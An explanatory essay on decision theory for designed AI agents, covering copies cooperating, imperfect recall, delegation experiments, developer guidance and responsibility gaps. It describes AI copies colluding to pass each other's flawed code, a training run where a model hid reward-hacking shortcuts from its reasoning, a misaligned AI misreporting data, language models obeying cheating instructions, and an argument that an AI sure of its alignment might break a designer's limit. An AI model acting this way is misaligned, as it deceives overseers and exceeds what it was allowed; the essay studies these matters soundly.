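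For an FDT agent, it also matters why the programs match. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an opponent that copies the agent's act 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. They think UDT should treat the opponent's act as depending partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance, which again gives 1.6 and 1.4. But if two programs usually agree only because their designers trained them on similar data, an FDT agent may regard the match as mere correlation and so defect. Soares and Fallenstein say they have no general method for distinguishing the two cases.

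The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more vivid version in *Can you control the past*. The authorities copy a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. They put the two copies far apart in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard. Each copy can send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for itself. Whatever one copy writes on its whiteboard, the other writes as well. They could not make the boards differ even if someone offered them $10 million to do it. Carlsmith thinks it would be "totally crazy" to take the $1,000. With these payoffs, an EDT agent sends the million whenever *q* exceeds 50.05%, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

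Carlsmith also objects to the numbers a CDT agent uses. An agent that is 99% confident its copy will defect values cooperating at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But no copy in this situation should expect $10,000 from cooperating, because a copy that cooperates gets $1,000,000.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the rooms may be too far apart for even a light signal to reach the other copy before it chooses. Whatever the other copy does, taking the $1,000 leaves this one $1,000 richer. She may accept that the copies will act alike and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

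One commenter on Carlsmith's essay attacks the argument from logical necessity. Suppose both copies have defected. One can then prove both that the other copy would have cooperated if this one had, and that it would still have defected. The program always defects on this input, so "this copy cooperated" is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. Carlsmith says that only two outcomes are possible, both copies cooperating or both defecting. The commenter replies that only the outcome determined by the program's code is possible.

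Like any deterministic program, a copy can compare its possible acts only by supposing that it does something it won't do. The dispute is over what else it should suppose is different. A CDT agent holds the other copy's act fixed. Carlsmith supposes that both copies' acts change together, because he thinks an agent should never plan for an outcome it knows can't happen, such as the two copies acting differently.

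Carlsmith says his argument for cooperating is equally good before and after the copying, and that he isn't merely recommending a disposition to cooperate. If he is right, cooperating is the better act, and we don't need to derive that from what a designer should have chosen. An EDT agent reaches the same conclusion without considering policies. So someone can think that copies should cooperate and still reject the policy view.

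Real copies will seldom receive identical inputs. Carlsmith expects their choices to stay strongly correlated despite small differences, such as one copy seeing a blue hat and the other a red one. A light that shows one copy that the other has already chosen is a greater threat to cooperation, because the copy may then reason that it has nothing to lose by defecting. But *Notes on "Can you control the past"* points out that two instances of the part of a mind that makes this decision are enough for cooperation, and these are much easier to find than two instances of a whole mind.

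All of this assumes that the copies want different things. If both wanted to maximise the companies' total gain, CDT copies would cooperate too, like the caring negotiators that Schwarz suggests building. The theories would then recommend the same choice.

### One program that runs twice and forgets

Copies that share a goal can still find it hard to decide each act separately. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver is going home at night on a highway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

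A self-driving car that erased its memory after every exit would have the same problem. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons why real AI systems might forget. Privacy rules may forbid an AI driving assistant from storing what it learns about the human driver. Many users may also run the same source code in different places, and it can be useful to treat the instances as one agent that doesn't remember what it did elsewhere.

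A program that always exits gets 0, and one that always continues gets 1. It can do better by choosing at random. If it continues with probability *p* at each exit, its expected value is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A designer should therefore make the program continue two times in three.

Now consider the program when it reaches an exit. In three trips, it reaches the first exit three times and the second exit twice on average, so it might give a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose it takes for granted that any other run will continue with probability 2/3. Exiting is then worth

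3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

If it continues from the first exit, it will get home with probability 1/3 and reach the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. Continuing is therefore worth

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two acts are equally good, so the program has no reason to depart from the best policy. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, conclude that there is no paradox. They hold that the driver controls only his action at his current exit, though he knows that he will reason the same way at the other.

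Piccione and Rubinstein also consider that the program might assume it will follow any rule it adopts now at the next exit too. If it still gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first exit, it will value a rule of continuing with probability 1/3 at 9/5 and its original rule at only 8/5, so it will want to switch. But a program that reasons like this will switch at the first exit on every trip, and its trips will then be worth only 1 on average. The only rule it would never want to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

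Piccione and Rubinstein still think the best policy is obviously the one to commit to. But in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they deny that Aumann, Hart and Perry have found the only reasonable way to think at the exit. They ask why the driver should believe that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. This is the same dispute as the one about copies, with the driver's later self in place of the other copy.

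The answer also depends on how the program estimates where it is. Counting runs gives a probability of 3/5 that it is at the first exit. The program could instead divide the probability of each kind of trip equally among the runs on that trip, which gives 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Philosophers call these methods thirding and halving, after the probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2 that they give in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. The table shows the rule that each combination of method and decision theory supports. The CDT agent assumes its other run won't change, and the EDT agent assumes both runs follow the same rule.

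| Estimate of location | Decision theory | Probability of continuing | Expected value of the trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thirding | CDT | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Halving | CDT | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Thirding | EDT | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Halving | EDT | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Only two combinations support the best policy here: CDT with thirding, and EDT with a version of halving. Tewolde and colleagues, building on work by Oesterheld and Conitzer, report that the best policy always passes the tests of both combinations. Conitzer's practical lesson for designers is that it may not matter which theory of location an AI system uses if they combine it with the right decision theory.

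The best policy passes these tests, but worse policies can pass them too. Suppose two copies of a program must each choose a radio channel. They gain 2 if both choose channel 1, 1 if both choose channel 2, and nothing if they choose differently. If a CDT agent expects its copy to choose channel 2, it will choose channel 2 as well. A designer would have picked channel 1 for both. An EDT agent would also pick channel 1 here, but EDT agents can likewise settle on a worse policy when copies that receive different information have to coordinate.

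Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, can find policies that pass the CDT test, because these are roughly the policies that no small adjustment would improve. A designer who trains a program this way may therefore end up with the equivalent of channel 2.

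Even when reasoning about each act separately agrees with the best policy, it doesn't replace comparing policies. At the exit, the program finds that exiting and continuing are equally good, so it has to compare policies to work out that it should continue two times in three.

### What counts as the same program

Under FDT, an agent should consider every place where its decision function runs, so the agent needs a way to recognise that function elsewhere. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether an agent could still do this if the other program were written in an unfamiliar programming language or if somebody had deliberately scrambled its code.

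In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that gives the same outputs, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses its sign. If a minus sign marks positive numbers in the foreign country, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill argues that nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is right, so there is no fact about whether they run the same algorithm. He adds that with enough freedom of interpretation, part of the US economy might be running an agent's decision function. The agent would then have to imagine a different economy whenever it imagined making a different choice.

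A 2026 proposal replaces the question of whether two algorithms are really the same with a practical test. Two processes count as equivalent if someone can build a mapping between their inputs and outputs and check that it works. For the calculators, the mapping adds or removes a minus sign. To check a mapping between two programs, an engineer can compare their code, or feed both many inputs and search hard for one where the mapping fails. The mapping doesn't have to cover everything the programs do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is enough to know that both will cooperate or both will defect.

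Under this proposal, an agent starts from what CDT recommends and departs from it only if it finds a mapping it can exploit. Suppose A's program is confident to degree *r* that a mapping to B's program holds, and assumes that B's program will defect if it doesn't. Cooperating is worth 2*r* and mutual defection, the CDT outcome, is worth 1, so A's program cooperates when *r* exceeds 1/2. The threshold is lower than EDT's 3/4 because A's program never expects to gain 3 by defecting against a cooperator.

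This is a good answer to the example of the economy, since nobody can give an agent a usable mapping from its choices to the economy. It also shows that the calculators matter less than they seem to. The right choice for A's program depends on which of B's acts goes with which of its own. If B's program always did the opposite of A's, one could describe the two as running the same algorithm in different notation, but A's program should still defect, because it would gain 3.

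The test doesn't settle the dispute with causal decision theorists, though. They can accept that the mapping holds and that B's copy will certainly do the same as A's, and still think that A's copy should defect. The test also makes the right act depend on which mappings an agent can find, so the right act could differ for two agents in the same situation.

### Programs that are only similar

Similar programs raise a further difficulty, because the best policy may be to cooperate sometimes and defect sometimes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies whether a CDT agent can find the best policy by allowing that it might be a simulation. The same reasoning led a CDT agent to cooperate with a simulator. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or the predictor's simulation, this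 reasoning makes taking one box worth $499,500 more than taking both.

One of their examples can be adapted to the negotiating game. Suppose B's program runs three separate simulations of A's program. It does what the majority of them do with probability 5/6, and the opposite with probability 1/6. If A's program cooperates with probability *x*, A gains most when *x* is about 0.85:

| How often A's program cooperates | A's expected gain |
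| --- | --- |
| Never | 1.33 |
| 85% of the time | 1.74 |
| Always | 1.67 |

Always cooperating isn't best, because when all three simulations cooperate, one defection wouldn't change the majority.

A's program runs four times, once in the real negotiation and three times in simulation, so it can assign a probability of 1/4 to being any given run. If its other runs cooperate 85% of the time, the expected gain from tipping the majority in a simulation equals the expected loss from cooperating in the real negotiation. A CDT agent then has no reason to depart from cooperating 85% of the time, which is the best policy. But if its other runs always defect, it has no reason to cooperate either, because one cooperating simulation out of three isn't a majority.

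Most similar programs don't simulate each other. Cooper and colleagues show that an agent A can often reason as if it and a similar program B did, provided that B's behaviour changes smoothly as A's policy changes. If B's behaviour jumps at some point, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs about location will lead a CDT agent to the best policy.

Designers have an easier task if the programs can observe how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse a game in which each designer submits a policy, and each policy receives a number measuring how much the two policies differ. A simple policy cooperates if the number is at or below some threshold and defects otherwise. For two such policies, the number is the gap between their thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, for example,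 the gap is 1/4, so the first policy cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

If both designers choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose A's designer lowers her threshold by a small amount *d*. Her policy now defects with probability 2*d*, because its threshold is lower and the gap is wider. The wider gap also makes B's policy defect with probability *d*. In the negotiating game, A gains 2*d* by cooperating less and loses 2*d* because B cooperates less, so A's payoff doesn't change. If mutual cooperation were worth 3 to each company and a lone defector got 4, A would lose *d* by lowering the threshold.

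This argument needs only CDT, because the designer's choice of policy affects the number the other policy receives. Oesterheld and colleagues say they take the designers' point of view to avoid the philosophical dispute about what the agents should do.

They prove that with a suitable measure of difference, designers can reach any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to, including lopsided outcomes, as in program games. But they also prove that the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff under some natural conditions: the game is symmetric, each player's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff, and no policy looks more similar to a given policy than its own copy does. The main idea is that a designer getting less than the other could submit a copy of the other's policy. Similarity can therefore settle the bargaining problem that FairBot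 leaves open.

To see whether machine learning could find these equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues trained small neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation was worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff was −2.77.

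The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training but less after the second. The researchers supplied the measure of similarity. Two companies would need a measure that both trusted, and each would gain by making its program look more similar to the other's than it was.

### Copies of language models

Many customers may deploy the same language model, so copies could easily meet in a negotiation. The company that trained the model is then roughly in the position of the single designer. It chooses the weights for both sides and may instruct the model to think in policies. But each customer adds its own instructions, which can make the copies behave very differently. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, the agents that wrote programs for each other all used Kimi K2, but they played differently depending on whether the researchers had told them to be honest or to deceive.

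Copies can also differ by chance, because companies usually run language models with some randomness. Suppose each copy cooperates with probability *x*, independently of the other, and knows what *x* is. One copy's act then gives no evidence about the other's, and an EDT agent that compares cooperating with defecting on this basis will defect. If it could choose *x* for both copies, it would set *x* to 1, because each company gains 1 + *x* on average.

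If a copy doesn't know *x*, its own act gives it some evidence about what the other copy will do. Suppose *x* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The copies then match 82% of the time, which is above EDT's threshold of 75%, so an EDT agent cooperates. If *x* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, they match only 68% of the time, and an EDT agent defects. The company that trains the model should make it cooperate in both cases if it wants both customers to do well. So even when the copies have identical weights, a modest amount of randomness can make EDT recommend a different act from the one the designer should choose.

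For the same reason, a high rate of cooperation between copies wouldn't show that a model was reasoning about copies, since it might cooperate with everyone. A better experiment would vary the payoffs and whether the model was told it faced a copy or a different model with the same record of cooperating. A model that reasoned like an EDT agent should stop cooperating once the rate at which copies make the same choice fell below the threshold for those payoffs.

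Cooperation between copies can also harm the people who deploy them. Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to write software and another to review it, and later swaps their roles. If each copy's goal is to get good reviews, each may let the other's shortcuts pass, reasoning that a copy of itself will do the same. Relative to the copies' goals, this is mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the company gets worse software. Cooperation can harm customers too. If two shops use the same pricing program, its copies may keep prices high.

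The company can make such cooperation less likely by using a different model as the reviewer, since different models are less likely to act alike. It could also try to build a model that ignores its correlation with copies when it reviews their work, but that model might then defect against its copies in negotiations where the company wanted them to cooperate. The best policy for the copies' own scores is not the best policy for the company, so anyone who judges the copies' acts by the best policy has to specify whose goals the policy should serve.

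## What designers choose in practice

Researchers can ask ordinary people to program simple machines in a laboratory, then compare what those people program with what they do themselves. Companies that develop large AI models face the same kind of choice on a much larger scale, but they rarely write a model's policy directly, and training sometimes produces a policy they didn't want.

### Programming a machine to cooperate

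In 2019, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch published five experiments on self-driving cars, with 1,225 volunteers. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first. The researchers recruited 96 Americans online, and each played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with three other people. Their simulated cars stopped ten times, and at each stop a participant could turn on the air conditioning for comfort or leave it off to save energy. Half the participants decided at each stop, while the other half programmed their cars in advance. Those who programmed their cars were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off, however selfish or generous they considered themselves.

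In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch says that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the researchers to think AI representatives might make people more selfish. They now think programming makes people less selfish because it makes the short-term reward less prominent. Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that the researchers' second experiment supported this explanation.

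In the third experiment, participants could reprogram their cars during the game and still cooperated more than people who decided at each stop, so the benefit of programming doesn't seem to come only from binding people to a plan. The effect may not require a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes another study by de Melo, in which people treated others more fairly when they acted through machines. The result was the same when the researchers didn't mention programming and instead asked participants to choose a policy they would carry out themselves, by stating in advance what they would do in every possible situation.

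Programming an agent doesn't always make people more generous, though. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several studies in which people designed negotiating or trading agents to be more selfish than people usually are when they bargain directly.

Their own experiment used a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they lose it all. Each player keeps 20 units if everyone pays 2 every round, but only 4 on average if nobody pays anything.

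Eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves reached the target. So did 13 of the 15 groups whose players chose from five ready-made agents, and 7 of the 8 whose players set an agent's rules themselves. Taken together, the groups that used agents succeeded more often (20 of 23, against 8 of 12), but the samples are small, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

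A larger experiment gave a less favourable result. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied 460 people in 115 groups of four. The target was 80 units, and a group that missed it had only a 50% risk of losing everything. In some groups, each player could pay 0, 2 or 4 units each round, and in others, any whole number from 0 to 4. In both conditions, people who programmed agents paid something in more rounds than people who played for themselves. But with three amounts, their groups weren't significantly more successful at reaching the target, and with five they were significantly less successful than the groups that played for themselves, which reached it 91% of the time.

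The programmers were willing to contribute but had trouble hitting the target. With three amounts, their groups paid in about 92 units on average in the first game, which was more than they needed. A person who sees in the last round that the account is 3 units short can pay 3 units, but someone writing a policy has to foresee this and include a rule for it. So people may choose a more cooperative policy than they would follow in the moment and still get a worse result.

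### Telling a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that delegation made people less honest. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or gave instructions to a machine. The second study had 801 participants, and those in the machine conditions could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results closely matched those of the first study.

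| How the participant made the reports | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule giving the number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they could get a false report from the machine without spelling out the lie. Somebody who turns a dial towards profit can pretend not to know what will happen, unlike somebody who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6". They hadn't expected the drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules.

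The percentages exaggerate some of the differences, because the dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest. A person who set it at random would have chosen the honest setting about 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed share. However, the researchers also compared the numbers reported in each condition, which avoids this problem, and their main findings held.

They then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In this die task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. Four language models obeyed about 95%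 of these instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

### Why people become more generous in one case and less honest in the other

In the car experiment, people who acted for themselves faced an immediate temptation, which was weaker for people who planned ahead. In the die experiment, people probably felt uncomfortable about lying, and delegating weakened that feeling too. So distance from the act can improve behaviour when people are resisting a temptation and worsen it when reluctance to lie keeps them honest. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it directly. The games also differed in who lost out when people were selfish. In the car game it was the other players, while in the die game it was only the researchers.

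Neither experiment shows which choices were right. In the car game, nobody could read a participant's program before choosing, and a person could follow any rule that a car could. If the people who programmed and the people who decided at each stop wanted the same things, some of them must have chosen badly by their own standards, but the difference in their behaviour doesn't show which group did. The policy view doesn't favour the programmers either, because it holds that people should follow the best policy, which may not be the one they choose in advance.

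The die task is easier to judge because a rule to always report six produces the same false reports as telling the lies oneself. Even people who reject the Reduction to Acts Thesis can condemn the rule and the lies equally. Francis and Karhu's exceptions require either that other people respond to the program or that the designer doesn't know who will be harmed, and neither is true here.

### What developers write down

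A company that trains a language model can't specify what the model should do in response to every message it might receive. The company instead chooses examples, norms and rewards, which shape the model's behavior indirectly. It still has to decide what sort of policy to aim for, and some companies publish their decisions.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. Because Claude usually can't check who is writing to it, Anthropic advises it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Under this guidance, some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt people. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little damage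 or a lot of good.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (May 2024) reaches similar conclusions through examples. In one, the model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should answer a user who claims to own a shop and asks about common shoplifting methods. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may be lying, but reasons that the model should assume good intentions because the information isn't very dangerous and is useful to real shop owners. Anthropic asks the model to consider everyone who might send a message, whereas OpenAI's example gives the answer that this reasoning would produce.

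### The same question from a million people

Suppose a million people ask a model how to open a common type of door lock without a key. A thousand of them are burglars. The answer is worth $5 to each of the others, who are mostly locked out or curious. It also allows one burglar in ten to carry out a break-in that would otherwise have failed, at a cost of $5,000 each time. Answering everyone has a net value of

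999,000 × $5 − 100 × $5,000 = $4,495,000.

The model should answer. Now suppose a million people ask how to make a virus more contagious, and only one of them wants to cause an epidemic. If the answer gives that person a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. Even if the answer is again worth $5 to everybody else, the benefits total only about $5 million, so the model should refuse.

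The policy view adds nothing in either case. If a model considers a single message about the lock and assigns a 1/1,000 probability that it came from a burglar, the expected value of answering is about $4.50, which is the total divided by a million. Imagining all the senders helps us remember the rare dangerous one, but someone who judges each act separately can imagine them too.

The two approaches differ when senders respond to the policy. Suppose the model gives better instructions for high-security locks to anyone who claims to be a locksmith. At first, 9,990 real locksmiths and 10 burglars make this claim each month. The instructions are worth $20 to each locksmith, and each burglar who gets them causes an expected $5,000 of harm, so answering produces $199,800 in benefits and $50,000 in expected harm. Then word spreads, and 1,000 burglars a month start claiming to be locksmiths. The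 expected harm rises to $5 million, so the company retrains the model to refuse. The burglars give up, and after a while the claims again come from 9,990 locksmiths and 10 burglars.

Answering the next message would now be worth about $15 on average. A single answer wouldn't bring the burglars back, but a policy of answering would. On the policy view, the model is right to refuse. On the two-question view, the company was right to train it to refuse, although answering this one message would do more good. On the designers-only view, the moral question is whether the company is treating honest locksmiths fairly.

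Copies complicate the example, because a model that answers one such message will probably answer all similar ones. A copy that reasons by EDT or FDT may therefore refuse. Anthropic mentions correlation in its constitution for a simpler reason. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, and these add up. If a thousand independent clerks each have a 1% chance of misjudging a certain kind of request, about ten will get it wrong. If a thousand copies always agree and have the same 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that none will get it wrong and a 1% chance that all will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a thousand simultaneous mistakes may be much harder to repair. A causal decision theorist can accept this as a reason to train the model to be cautious.

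Anthropic also sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, and wants Claude to keep to them even when given a persuasive argument for crossing one. The company concedes that a limit might be wrong in a particular case. This fits the two-question view better than the policy view, because the company can be right to train a model never to cross a line even though crossing it might occasionally be the better act.

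### When training produces a different policy

Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgment rather than impose rules, partly because training Claude to follow a narrow rule can change its character more broadly. For example, if Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping people.

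Google has measured a departure of this kind. It trains models partly by rewarding successful solutions, and a model may learn to get the reward through a shortcut that doesn't really do the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Admitting to a shortcut could therefore reduce the model's reward.

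During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to 80.

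In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty on reasoning caused the silence, although it comes from only one pair of runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

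Developers also may not know what a finished model can do. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that revealed it didn't exist yet.

As with the chess program that nobody could have improved, the designer's choice doesn't settle whether the act was good. Google's engineers should have kept the penalty away from the written reasoning, but to judge whether a particular shortcut was acceptable, we have to compare it with the task's purpose or with the policy the engineers were trying to produce.

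### Choosing for an AI that may be misaligned

Designers who can't be sure what policy their training has produced also have to decide how much freedom to give the finished system. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) analyze this decision mathematically in *Friend or Foe*. In their model, a designer lets an AI system choose which patients receive a risky treatment. The designer gains 1 for each treated patient who benefits and loses 1 for each who doesn't. The AI aims either to maximize the designer's payoff (aligned) or to minimize it (misaligned), and the designer doesn't know which.

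Checking the AI's claims against known statistics isn't enough. An earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025), gives an example in which a treatment helps 40% of patients, who all share a trait that the other 60% lack. A misaligned AI reports that the treatment helps two thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the overall rate, which the designer knows. But if the designer believes the report, they will treat only the patients who can't benefit.

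In the 2026 model, the designer has two safeguards. One is to fix the number of patients the AI may treat. The other is to limit how much the AI's information can reveal about who will benefit. The designer then judges each arrangement by

η × (worst-case payoff) + (1 − η) × (best-case payoff),

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that measures caution. It isn't simply the probability that the AI is misaligned, because the worst case also assumes that the information turns out to be as useful as possible for doing harm.

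Suppose 400 of 900 patients would benefit, and the designer is fairly cautious, with η = 5/8. In the limited arrangement in the table, the AI may learn that a patient is certain to benefit, but nothing it learns can lower a patient's chance of benefiting below 1/3.

| Arrangement | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Designer's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
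| Unlimited information | 400 | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| Limited information | 150 | +150 | −50 | +25 |

With unlimited information, a misaligned AI can choose to treat 400 patients who won't benefit. With limited information, at least a third of the patients it treats must benefit, so the worst it can do is treat 50 who benefit and 100 who don't. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the limited arrangement is the best possible one for this designer.

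Limiting only the number of patients wouldn't have helped, because when information is unlimited, the designer loses a point in the worst case for every point gained in the best case by allowing more treatment. Restricting information improves this tradeoff because it can take more away from a misaligned AI than from an aligned one. For patients who probably won't benefit, the designer should allow evidence that treatment will help and restrict evidence that it will fail. For patients who probably will benefit, the designer should do the reverse.

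The designer should also rely on the AI most where the outcome is least certain. Suppose treatment helps 4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39, 7/10 of those aged 40 to 75, and 1/10 of those over 75. As the designer becomes more cautious, she should first stop using the AI for the oldest group, then for the middle group, and last for the youngest, whose success rate is closest to one half.

The model is too pessimistic for many real systems. The AI in Google's training run took shortcuts, but nothing suggests that it was trying to do as much damage as it could. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment for later work, along with giving an AI more freedom as its record improves. Their result still shows that the best arrangement for a designer who is unsure whether her AI is aligned can differ greatly from the best one when she knows it is. In the example, 250 patients who would have benefited from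 treatment don't get it because the designer is cautious.

Now suppose an aligned AI discovers who these patients are and can treat them despite the limit. Treating them would do exactly what the designer wants. Yet she has good reason to prefer an AI that keeps to the limit, because a misaligned AI would claim to have made the same discovery. Someone who takes the two-question view can say the designer was right to impose the limit and the aligned AI would do better to break it. A supporter of the policy view must decide whose uncertainty counts. If it is the designer's, the AI should keep to the limit. If it is the AI's own, and the AI has always been certain it is aligned, the best policy may be to break the limit.

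## Who is responsible for what a program does

People can agree about what a designer should have chosen and what her program should have done, and still disagree about who is responsible when the program hurts somebody. "Responsible" has several meanings. A driver who has her first epileptic seizure at the wheel and hits a parked car has caused the damage, but she isn't to blame. She may still owe the car's owner an explanation, and it may be fair for her insurer to pay for the repair. Whether someone caused a harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, and whether they are to blame depends on what they knew and could control. Whether they owe an explanation depends on who has a right to ask for one, and who should pay depends on who can fairly bear the loss.

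### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that some machines do harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. Matthias assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, so control and responsibility pass to her. For example, someone who burns her house down while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

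Machines that keep learning after they are put into use don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay wasn't a flaw in the usual sense either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

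Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. He also describes a Mars vehicle that falls into a hole because a sandstorm blocks the remote operator's view. Nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost, for example through taxes or insurance. The executive could be compensated in the same way without anyone being to blame. Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers. The manufacturer chose to sell a machine that would sometimes cause delays, even though nobody controlled that particular one.

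In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) describes a case where money is not enough, in which an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and its commander didn't choose this one. Sparrow thinks nobody can punish the weapon either, because it can't suffer in a way that we would find morally compelling. According to The Gradient, he believes we owe it even to our enemies that someone accept responsibility for their deaths, so he considers using such weapons unjust.

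### The case against a gap

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answer Sparrow by treating autonomous weapons like other engineering risks. If engineers rightly build a bridge to withstand the worst rain in 500 years, and heavier rain brings it down, nobody is to blame. Likewise, Simpson and Müller think an army may use robots if they endanger civilians less than human soldiers would and the risk is as low as technology allows. The Gradient objects that we would still blame a soldier who committed a war crime, however well she had been trained. That is true, but it counts against using robots only if robots also make choices they could be blamed for.

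*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument, whose presuppositions it considers incoherent. One way to support this charge is to ask whether the weapon really decides anything. If it does, the weapon itself may be to blame. If it doesn't, it is a tool, and we should look at the people who made and used it. But tools sometimes fail even when everyone has been careful, so this dilemma doesn't guarantee that somebody is to blame.

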